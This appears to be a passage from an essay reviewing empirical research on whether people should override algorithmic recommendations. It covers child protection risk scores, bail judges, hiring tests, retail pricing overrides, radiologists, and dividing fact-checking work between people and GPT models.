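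Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected maltreatment a year and can't visit every family, so some give their staff a risk score to help them choose. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studies a Colorado county where the score estimates how likely the agency is to remove a child to foster care within two years. The designers chose removal because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's records. But removal is a decision by officials. A child can suffer serious harm without being removed, and the chance of removal depends partly on how officials have treated similar families in the past.

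In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) argue that researchers could record a sensible override as under-reliance if they judged a hotline worker by whether a removal followed. The worker may trust a score as an estimate of long-term risk and still act against it, because the content of the call, the staff available and any recent investigation matter too.

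Those who favour deferring to the machine can reply that a proxy only has to be a better guide than the person's own judgement. The Colorado score partly meets that standard. Among children whose scores the staff never saw, those with higher scores later had more hospital visits of kinds associated with maltreatment, although the developers had no hospital records to train it on. People who set a proxy aside may also be pursuing a goal that nobody endorsed, such as avoiding blame. And if the target is wrong, the agency can train the machine on a better one. Retraining is a weaker answer in child protection, where much maltreatment never comes to anyone's attention and so never enters the data.

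### High risk is not the same as high benefit

Suppose an agency can visit only one of two families. In the first, the child has a 40% chance of serious harm, but a social worker visited last month and another visit would lower the chance only to 38%. In the second, the chance is 15%, and a visit would lower it to 5%. A ranking by risk sends the investigator to the first family. Over 100 such pairs, that would prevent two cases of serious harm, while visiting the second family each time would prevent ten. What should guide the choice is

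benefit = expected harm without the visit − expected harm with it

A risk score estimates at most the first term. This is a practical problem in Colorado, where investigators had already visited 30% of the children with the highest score in the year before the new report.

Ranking children by risk can give the right order. If a visit halved the danger for every child, those at greatest risk would also gain most. Where the proportional reduction differs between children, statisticians can try to estimate the benefits directly, ideally from randomised trials. Defenders of deference can add that workers can't observe benefits directly either, since a worker who sends an investigator never learns what would have happened otherwise. This is a fair objection to confident claims of professional intuition, but it doesn't justify a rule of following the risk score, because a worker who knows about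 last month's visit has good reason to expect less from another one.

### When a fault corrupted the scores

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, gave its hotline workers a similar tool in August 2016. For each call, the tool scored every child in the family from 1 to 20 on the risk of removal and the risk of another report, and showed workers the highest score. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

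The county later discovered that faulty database queries had replaced some of the model's inputs with zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore compare the score that workers saw with the one they should have seen. The two were usually equal or close, but sometimes the error was large enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

Workers did take the tool into account. Among cases whose correct score warranted a "mandatory" label, they investigated 58% before the county introduced the tool and 71% afterwards. But their decisions followed the correct score, which they couldn't see, more closely than the score on the screen. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

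The workers were better at catching scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of other cases in that range. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited in this band and 15% of the rest, so the workers had not simply been overcautious. Scores that were too high made much less difference to the workers' decisions, except in the top band.

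Workers could do this because they heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct values. The fault therefore left them with correct information that the model was supposed to use but lacked. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and staff who start out with a score on the screen might check the records less. The study compares workers' decisions with the machine's own correct score, so it is good evidence that people can protect a system against bad data, but it can't show that they improve on a machine that is working properly.

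### A trial with a score that workers could ignore

Grimon and Mills tested whether a score helps when staff are free to disregard it. Their trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children in the Colorado county. A computer randomly assigned each household to a group whose scores staff could see or to a control group whose scores were hidden. Families kept their assignment if someone reported them again.

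Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and had to agree unanimously on what to do. One member read out the account of the call, and the team could then look up the score if there was one. Scores ran from 1 (less than a 0.5% chance of removal within two years) to 20 (a 48% chance). The model drew mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and used nothing from the new call. Staff could already look up nearly all the records it used. They consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

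Injury-related hospital admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. The teams investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, so extra investigations can't explain the difference. The injury result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the researchers had not specified in advance how they would combine the six.

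The teams achieved this even though they investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones. Seeing the scores barely changed that, but it did change which children they chose. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the tool, compared with 6% when it did not. Children whom teams with the tool decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards than uninvestigated children in the control group, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

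There is a possible explanation in the teams' discussion notes. With the tool, teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", which relate a report to the family's history. Grimon and Mills infer that a quick summary of the past freed staff to ask what had changed and who else was in the home, which they could not learn from the score. The reduction in harm came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those whose notes contained question marks or words like "unclear".

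This account fits the results, but word counts are a rough measure of attention. The differences are small, and one of the two is just short of statistical significance. The trial also cannot rule out that any number on the screen, whatever its value, would have prompted staff to think about the family's history.

It is harder to establish whether the teams did better than the score would have done alone, because no group of children had their cases decided by the algorithm. State law prevented this, since it requires an investigation for some allegations even if the family has no history, and forbids one where the allegation doesn't amount to abuse or neglect.

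Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of control-group children with the highest scores. They used the child's actual outcome when the team's decision had matched this rule. They assumed that children the team had investigated outside the top 30% would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the algorithm. For children in the top 30% whom the team had not investigated, the researchers reduced the recorded harm by an assumed benefit of investigation and tried a range of values for that benefit.

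At realistic values, teams with the tool outperformed this best case for the algorithm, but by too little to rule out chance. Since the assumptions favored the algorithm, the teams probably would have beaten it. That would make them an exception to the average result for people and machines working together, though the evidence is an estimate rather than a direct comparison.

A separate analysis tested whether the county should have made investigations compulsory at the highest scores. Among children who scored 20 and were not investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool but only 0.1 above with it, so a compulsory rule would have had much less room to reduce harm once the tool was in use.

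The trial's findings on equality are more tentative. The gaps in harm between Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children and their peers appeared to shrink by more than half, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Teams with the tool investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, while the control group had a large gap. But only 170 children in the trial were Black. Ranking families by score alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than staff chose without any tool.

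All of this evidence comes from one county, where groups made the decisions. A worker deciding alone has no colleagues to question a hunch, and might override the score less wisely or follow it more passively. The county had also deliberately kept the model's inputs narrow, and its staff knew that only they were weighing the details of the call. A model that also used those details might predict better, but staff would then have less information that the model lacked, and would find it harder to know when to disagree.

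## Do people who override do worse? Evidence from hiring, courts and operations

The deference view predicts that the people who override a good machine least will get the best results. But if people override mostly because they know facts the machine lacks, frequent overriders should do better. Freestyle chess left no record of overrides, and whole teams decided together in the Colorado child protection trial, so neither shows whether individuals who override more do worse. Some employers and courts do record the recommendation, each person's decision and the outcome.

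### Hiring managers and a colour-coded test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that fill low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. A testing company had built an online questionnaire by checking which answers predicted later performance. The questionnaire rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the colour but let them choose whom to hire. Using the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people.

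The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. This matters a lot in such jobs, because half of those who left did so within 99 days, and the firms had paid for their training. Firms introduced the test at different times in different places, and workers hired with it stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it, so the colours contained useful information.

A manager makes an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one goes unhired. The manager may have learned something in the interview that the test missed, or may be biased or overconfident. Both would lead to more exceptions, but the first would improve the quality of hires and the second would lower it. If managers made exceptions only when they knew better, those who made more of them should end up with better workers, so if they end up with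 worse ones, bias or error must explain at least some of the exceptions.

To compare managers fairly, the researchers divided the number of exceptions each manager made by the most they could have made with the same applicants. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each colour. The yellow applicant was hired over two greens, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellows over all three greens would have counted as six, so the exception rate is 2/6, or one third. The average rate in the data was 22%.

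Managers who made more exceptions tended to make worse hires. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points) was associated with job stays that were 6–7% shorter. Six firms recorded output per hour, covering about a quarter of all hires, and in this group the workers chosen by frequent exception-makers were no more productive. The evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that managers accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers.

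The main weakness is that the data record whom managers hired but not whom they offered jobs. If every green applicant turns a job down and the manager then hires a yellow, that hire counts as an exception, though the manager never chose to make one. An unattractive workplace would produce many of these false exceptions and would also lose its workers quickly, even if its managers had excellent judgement. Comparing managers within the same location removes much of this problem. The result also held when the sample was limited to cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where it is less likely that every green had refused. Still, a manager who is bad at persuading good applicants to accept would look like someone who ignores the test.

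Hoffman and colleagues also followed applicants whom a manager had passed over but who were hired at the same workplace in a later month. Among them, greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though the estimate is noisy. The gap was clearer when managers had hired reds first. The greens they had passed over stayed 14% longer than those reds, and the yellows 12% longer. This comparison may make the test look better than it is, because managers may have gone back for the best of the applicants they had passed over.

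The study doesn't show what would have happened if managers had followed the test every time. The managers who made the most exceptions did worst, but some exceptions may still have been good. These managers had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because they generally didn't supervise the people they hired.

### Comparing each judge with the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared 62 bail judges with the algorithm itself, using 37,855 of the judges' decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime.

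A simple points system scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on both risks, using facts such as age and previous convictions. It recommended jail for the 16% with the highest score for a new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

Comparing misconduct rates directly would be unfair, because judges differ in leniency. A judge who releases nearly everyone takes on riskier defendants than one who jails a third of them, even if both are equally good at spotting risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 defendants out of 100, the algorithm's equivalent is to release the 80 with the lowest scores. Then:

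effect of discretion = misconduct rate among the 80 whom the judge released − misconduct rate among the 80 with the lowest scores

A judge scores zero if they rank defendants exactly as the algorithm does, even if they are more or less lenient than its designers intended. The score is positive if the judge chose worse than the algorithm would have, and negative if the judge chose better.

The last term is difficult to estimate. Suppose the judge jailed ten of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants. Nobody can observe whether those ten would have turned up for trial if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine* why researchers can't assume that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. The judge may have jailed them for a reason missing from the data, such as a threat against a witness, in which case they were probably more dangerous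 than their scores indicate.

Angelova and colleagues worked around this by comparing judges. Defendants went to whichever judge was on shift, so judges working at comparable times saw groups of defendants who differed only by chance. Among defendants below a certain score, for example, one judge might release 85%, another 92% and a third 98%. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for such a group against the misconduct rate among those released, fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. No outcomes are missing when everyone is released, so the misconduct rate at that point on the line estimates how often the whole group would have misbehaved. The estimate applies to every judge because they all saw the same mix of defendants.

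They repeated this for several cut-off scores to estimate the misconduct rate under the algorithm at release rates from about 70% to 100%. If the court had released everyone, the misconduct rate would have been 14.7%. If it had released only the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, a little over 80% of them, the rate would have been 13.8%.

On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random.

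The algorithm was only slightly better than a lottery. At a release rate of just over 80%, its misconduct rate was 13.8%, compared with 14.7% for random choice, so a judge whose rate was one percentage point higher than the algorithm's did worse than chance. The 69% figure is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 41% to 97%. Even so, the judges seem to have jailed many of the wrong people. They released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% misbehaved, which is more than the 14.7% expected if they had released everyone. If these figures are right, only about 9% of the people they jailed would have misbehaved, though this estimate is very rough.

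The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. This suggests that judges didn't look inaccurate merely because they were pursuing another goal, such as preventing violence even if a few more defendants missed court. The result for missed court dates is especially useful because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, arrest figures also depend on police resources.

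Extending the line is another obvious concern, though it required less extrapolation than it might seem, because many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants. Angelova and colleagues also tried a more cautious method, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and then allowed for the best and worst possible behaviour among the remaining defendants. By this method, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

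The evidence that some judges beat the algorithm is weaker. Ten per cent of the 62 judges is about six people, and given the margin of error, the true share could be close to zero. But the differences between judges appear to be real. A judge's record against the algorithm in the first half of their cases predicted their record in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after correcting for noise.

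### The same number of overrides, with different results

Judges who did better relative to the algorithm overrode it about as often as those who did worse. The researchers separated judges with at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm from the rest. The first group raised misconduct by an average of 3.5 percentage points, while the rest lowered it by 1.5. The two groups also released similar proportions of defendants at each risk score and gave similar weight to the facts that the algorithm used.

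The researchers then trained a model to predict each group of judges' decisions from those recorded facts alone. Both groups' predicted decisions would have led to nearly the same misconduct rate, slightly higher than the algorithm's. In reality, the stronger judges did better than their model and the weaker judges did worse. Dawes's finding that a model of an expert often beats the expert therefore held only for the weaker group, since the stronger judges tended to have a good reason when they departed from their usual pattern.

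The difference between the stronger and weaker judges seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm left out. Most of this information was in a written report, since judges generally decided before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The weaker judges were less likely than the stronger ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither strongly predicted misconduct. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult and people for whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, both of which did predict misconduct.

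Weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, while stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

Better prediction may explain only part of the gap. The stronger judges were 9 percentage points more likely to attach drug or alcohol conditions to a release and 13 percentage points more likely to require supervision, while the weaker ones relied more on cash bail. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, the stronger judges may have reduced it through these conditions as well as by choosing better whom to release.

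In hiring, the people who overrode most did worst, while among the judges the override rate did not predict skill. These findings are compatible because an override rate counts both corrections and mistakes. Suppose a machine gets 80 out of 100 yes/no cases right, and two people each override it 18 times. One corrects 12 errors and introduces six, finishing with 86 right answers, while the other corrects six and introduces 12, finishing with 74. An employer who looked only at how often they overrode would rate them equally. Override rates are a useful warning sign only after an employer has checked that frequent overriders among its own staff get worse results.

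The quality of the tool also matters. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues of the Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American risk tool. The tool made more errors than judges deciding without it, mostly because it recommended cash bail too readily. Judges who followed it more closely would presumably have made worse decisions.

### Firms that blocked overrides at random

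George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a trial by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha that tested how employees' overrides affected profits at an American car parts retailer. An algorithm flagged slow-selling products for removal from each store, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its choices. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. The retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random.

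Stores that honoured the overrides made 5.77% less profit. The overrides raised profit by more than 23% on products new to the market but lowered it on established and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range. The researchers attribute the gain on new products to what buyers learn from suppliers. A new part has no sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but buyers can ask suppliers how it is selling. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts through a dealership, so suppliers see the demand before an independent retailer does. Interviews confirmed that buyers and suppliers often had these conversations. On these results, a retailer would do better to accept overrides only for new parts than to apply one rule to every product.

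*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two similar experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer that employed three of the four researchers. An algorithm sets Zalando's prices by default, and managers who specialise in a category such as men's outdoor wear can replace them with deeper discounts. The managers may notice a trend before it shows up in sales data, but they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm prices each country separately.

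The first experiment covered about 32,000 products whose overrides the company expected to do badly, based on a comparison of its profit margin forecasts at the manager's price and at the algorithm's. Blocking these overrides for 15 days cut revenue by 60% but raised profit. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides regardless of how the company expected them to do. Among products that managers had tried to reprice, this cut revenue by 38% and had no significant effect on profit.

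That average combined good and bad overrides, which had very different effects. Profit fell when Zalando blocked the half of overrides it had predicted would do better. Blocking the other half appeared to raise profit, but by too little to rule out chance in this experiment. Zalando could therefore gain by screening overrides before they took effect, without taking discretion away from anyone. But both experiments lasted only about two weeks, too short to show whether clothes that didn't sell at the higher price needed a bigger discount later.

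The size of an override may also help distinguish good ones from bad ones. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) cites a 2009 study of demand forecasts at four supply-chain companies, in which small adjustments to the algorithm's forecast tended to make it less accurate and large ones to improve it. One plausible reason, which would fit the broken-leg argument, is that people make large changes when they know something specific, such as a planned promotion, and small ones when a number merely looks wrong.

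Overrides can also come from habit. In 2008 Zara, the Spanish clothing chain, tested a tool that recommended clearance prices. *Clearance pricing optimization for a fast fashion retailer* reports that the tool raised clearance revenue by about 6% in Belgian and Irish stores. When Zara introduced it more widely, managers often ignored its recommendations. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that managers were still following an older rule of thumb based on how soon stock would run out. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each additional week of stock made them 2.3% more likely to depart from the recommendation. The 6% gain is relative to the old manual process, so it doesn't measure how these overrides affected revenue.

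Some overrides are a reason to change the algorithm. Packing workers at Alibaba departed from an algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed them down on average. According to *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, some workers knew a better way to pack the order, while others were unable or unwilling to follow a complicated instruction exactly. The researchers built a new algorithm that predicted when workers would switch to a larger box and adjusted its instructions in advance. In a randomised trial, workers using it switched boxes for 23.8% of the packages it had targeted, compared with 29.5% under the old algorithm, and packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%. The workers overrode less because the instructions were easier to follow, so a falling override rate doesn't necessarily mean that people have become more deferential.

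### What a decisive test would need

The best test would record a person's decision in every case and, whenever it differed from the machine's, pick one of the two at random to take effect. Zalando's experiments came close to this. The managers in its first experiment didn't know about the test, which matters because people may put in less effort if they expect their work to be discarded at random.

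Secretly blocking overrides can show how they affect performance, but not what would happen if staff lost the power to make them. People who know they can't override may stop checking the algorithm's recommendations, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that limiting discretion could demoralise managers. To test this, an employer would have to give discretion to some randomly chosen staff and openly withhold it from others.

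Researchers would also need many decisions from each person to learn whether the people who follow an algorithm most closely perform best. The bail study had about 600 cases per judge, and its estimates were still too noisy to identify reliably which judges were better than the algorithm.

Courts have so far randomised whether judges receive a risk score. In what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as the first randomised field trial of such a score, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who received it followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. The trial tested the effect of giving advice, so it does not show whether judges were right to reject the recommendation in the other 30% of cases.

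Drawing lots to decide whether the judge or the algorithm prevails when they disagree would answer that. It would also fill in many of the missing outcomes, because it would free some defendants whom the judge wanted to jail. But it would jail others whom the judge would have freed, which is a strong reason not to do it. Sales forecasting avoids this problem because a company eventually learns how much it sold, whichever forecast it used. As long as it doesn't run out of stock, it can compare every past override with actual sales without blocking any overrides.

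## Do people and machines together beat the machine alone?

Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm that advised them, while the child protection teams in Colorado probably did better than their algorithm would have done alone. Laboratory experiments allow a more direct comparison, because many measure the performance of people alone, the machine alone, and people with the machine's advice. Researchers call it augmentation when people do better with advice than without it, and synergy when they also beat the machine. Augmentation is enough for an employer who must leave the decision to a person, perhaps because the law requires it. An employer who is free to choose should look for synergy, because without it the better of the two would do at least as well alone.

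### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted every result into Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. A g of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

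| People with a machine, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the machine was better | −0.54 |

Advice from the machine usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone mainly when people were already outperforming the machine.

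In one set of experiments in the collection, people with a machine's advice did worse than the machine alone on one task and better on another, although the interface, the pool of participants and the machines' accuracy were the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the machine 73%, and people with its advice 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the machine 73%, and people with its advice 90%.

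Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a machine's answer. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding that the machine's answer is wrong. Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. People tend to move only part of the way towards advice, so with a much better machine they end up between their own score and the machine's. That could explain the result for hotel reviews but not for birds, where the combined score was higher than either. Participants in the bird task must have followed the machine mostly when they would otherwise have been wrong.

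The kind of task also mattered. People working with machines scored 0.27 below the better of the two working alone when they chose from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 above it when they created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 results came from creative tasks, too few to establish that gain by itself, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Creative work may benefit because it is easy to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the machine doing the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each did the whole job, and the person then picked an answer. Showing people the machine's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

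The average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular workplace because results varied enormously between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out tasks that neither a person nor a machine can do alone, where working together might help most. Most importantly, the evidence concerns older systems. Machines have improved greatly since mid-2023, so they now outperform people at many more tasks, and the experiments found losses from combining the two when the machine was better than the person.

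### Why good advice did not help radiologists

In one of the most careful experiments of that period, radiologists did no better with help from a machine that outperformed most of them. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays. Some cases came with probabilities from CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier, some with the patient's clinical history, which CheXpert did not use, and others with both or neither. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

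CheXpert, a model that reads chest X-rays, agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its probabilities brought the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the model's but didn't improve their accuracy on average. Seeing patients' clinical histories, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The advice had no effect on average because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with it when the machine's estimated probability of an abnormality was below 20%, and worse when the estimate was in the middle of the range. The advice also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but harmed those who had been confident, correctly in most cases, that the abnormality was absent.

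Extra information should never harm someone who weighs it properly, because they can always disregard it. Agarwal and colleagues traced the harm to two mistakes by fitting the radiologists' estimates to an equation:

log-odds of final estimate = 0.26 × machine's evidence + 0.88 × log-odds of own estimate

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), and the machine's evidence is how far its figure should shift the log-odds of someone who hasn't seen the X-ray. If the radiologists' own reading and the machine's evidence were independent, each should get a weight of 1. By that standard, the radiologists gave the machine far too little weight compared with their own reading.

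The radiologists also treated the machine's estimate as independent evidence, although it was based on the same image. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow, decides that it is harmless, and puts the chance of disease at 10%. The machine, analyzing the same shadow, estimates 40%. This tells the radiologist very little, because they have already taken the shadow into account, but they raise their estimate as if they had received new evidence. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports Moehring's suggestion that a slightly weaker machine may help more if it draws on information the person hasn't seen.

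A hospital can't easily avoid the problem by giving the tool only to the radiologists it helps. Although 48% of the radiologists improved with advice, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the hospital would do better to divide cases between radiologists and the machine. For airspace opacity, one of the two main conditions they studied, the machine should decide almost all cases if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should work without seeing the machine's prediction.

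### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a general method for dividing cases and tested it on fact-checking. In July 2024, they asked 1,501 Americans to each judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. For each statement, they also saw a probability that it was true, which the researchers had derived from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true.

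Overall, participants were right 73.5% of the time. They would have scored 73.3% by copying the machine, so their own judgement seemed to add almost nothing. To see where it helped and where it hurt, the researchers estimated a function V(x), the probability that a person answers correctly after seeing the machine's probability x. The machine alone is right with probability x if it answers "true" and 1 − x if it answers "false", so it scores whichever is larger. These are three points on the two curves:

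| Machine's probability that the statement is true (x) | Machine alone | People who see x, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

Participants beat the machine when x was between 0.33 and 0.69 and did worse outside that range. At x = 0.5, where the machine could only guess at random, they scored 62%. When x was near 0 or 1, they too often preferred their own mistaken view and would have scored higher by following the machine's recommendation. A perfect reasoner would never score below the machine, since copying it is always an option.

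The best policy follows directly. For each statement, choose whichever has the higher expected accuracy:

best accuracy at x = the largest of V(x), x and 1 − x

The machine then decides the statements it is confident about and people decide the rest. V(x) is lowest in the middle and rises towards both ends, so people do better with precise figures than with vague ones. Suppose half the statements have an x of 24% and half an x of 81%. People who see the exact figures score 76% on average, while those who see only the overall average of about 53% score around 63%.

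Precise figures somewhat reduced people's effort. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the machine gave a 100% probability that it was true than when it gave 50%. But they gained more accuracy from the information than they lost by making less effort.

In September 2024 the researchers tested their predictions on about 2,000 new participants, each of whom worked under several policies:

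| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the machine's figures | 68.9% |
| People, with the machine's figures | 72.3% |
| Machine | 73.3% |
| Machine if confident, otherwise people without its figures | 74.7% |
| Machine if confident, otherwise people with its figures | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the machine beat full automation by 1.6 points, a statistically significant difference. Showing people the machine's figures for the statements left to them added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Almost all of the gain therefore came from people and the machine working separately. There was little left to gain from a cleverer arrangement, because a statistical model that combined each participant's estimate with the machine's reached only 75.3%.

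The participants' main fault was overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while getting people to weigh the machine's figures correctly would have added just 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, undervalued the machine more than they overvalued themselves. Professionals may know their own abilities better than amateurs do but be more suspicious of outside advice.

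People could also search the web, which this version of GPT-4o could not do. That advantage had little to do with judgement, and some of what people added on uncertain statements was probably the kind of private information that defenders of discretion emphasise.

Another way to keep people's judgement separate is to ask for it before they see any advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and a machine judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure using more than 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes. In all ten datasets, the procedure beat the usual practice of giving people advice, by an average of 4.45 points.

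The gain came from cases where the first person and the machine disagreed. This happened in roughly 34 cases out of 100, and the machine was right in 21 of them and wrong in 13. People who received the machine's advice accepted it in only 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of those where it was wrong, so they got about 17 or 18 of the 34 right. Second judges sided with the machine in 71% of the cases where it was right and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong, so they got about 21 right. Always siding with the machine would also have got 21 right. On these average figures, using a second judge does about as well as the machine alone, and it requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It is a good choice where a person has to approve every decision, but a weaker one where decisions can be automated.

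### As the machine improves

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also estimated what would happen if a much better machine replaced GPT-4o. They chose GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, and gave it web access. They kept V(x) from the 2024 experiment rather than recruiting new participants, and used Sol's probabilities for a random sample of 5,000 statements.

| Estimated accuracy on the sample | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
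|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with its figures | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of statements | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Giving people the final say on everything would have been slightly better than full automation with GPT-4o, but with Sol it would lower accuracy by more than three points. People would still do better with Sol than they did with GPT-4o, so an employer who looked only for augmentation would see an improvement and might never notice that full automation would be more accurate.

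The best policy still leaves about one statement in seven to people, but the gain over full automation falls from 2.3 points to 0.4 before rounding. In 1,000 statements, people would check 139 and get about four more right than Sol would have. The checking would take nearly two hours at the participants' average of 47 seconds per statement. The gain is small because Sol's figures are rarely close to 50%, and most of the statements left to people lie near the edges of the range, where people are only slightly better than Sol.

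Even this estimate may be too favorable to people. It assumes they would respond to a figure of 60% from Sol as they did to 60% from GPT-4o. But statements that Sol can't settle after searching the web may also be harder for a person with a search engine. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors by hand and found that in 12 the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous. If that sample is typical, Sol made genuine errors on only about 5% of the statements.

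An experiment with a newer machine and real participants gave a similar result. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) put questions on science, factual knowledge, long documents and deception to more than 420 members of the public and to GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The machine got 68.9% right, while the majority answer among the people was right 49.9% of the time. In 8.9% of cases the people were right and the machine was wrong, so always choosing the better answer could have raised the score to almost 78%. The best rule they found for dividing the questions between the people and the machine reached 69.3%.

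The rule failed because it relied on the machine's confidence, which was often as high for wrong answers as for right ones. On the deception questions, confidence identified errors no better than chance. Dividing cases by confidence works only if confidence tracks accuracy, and the fact-checkers had calibrated GPT-4o's confidence figures so that it did. The 0.4-point gain was far too small for the experiment to distinguish from zero. Specialists might also have caught more of the machine's mistakes than members of the public did.

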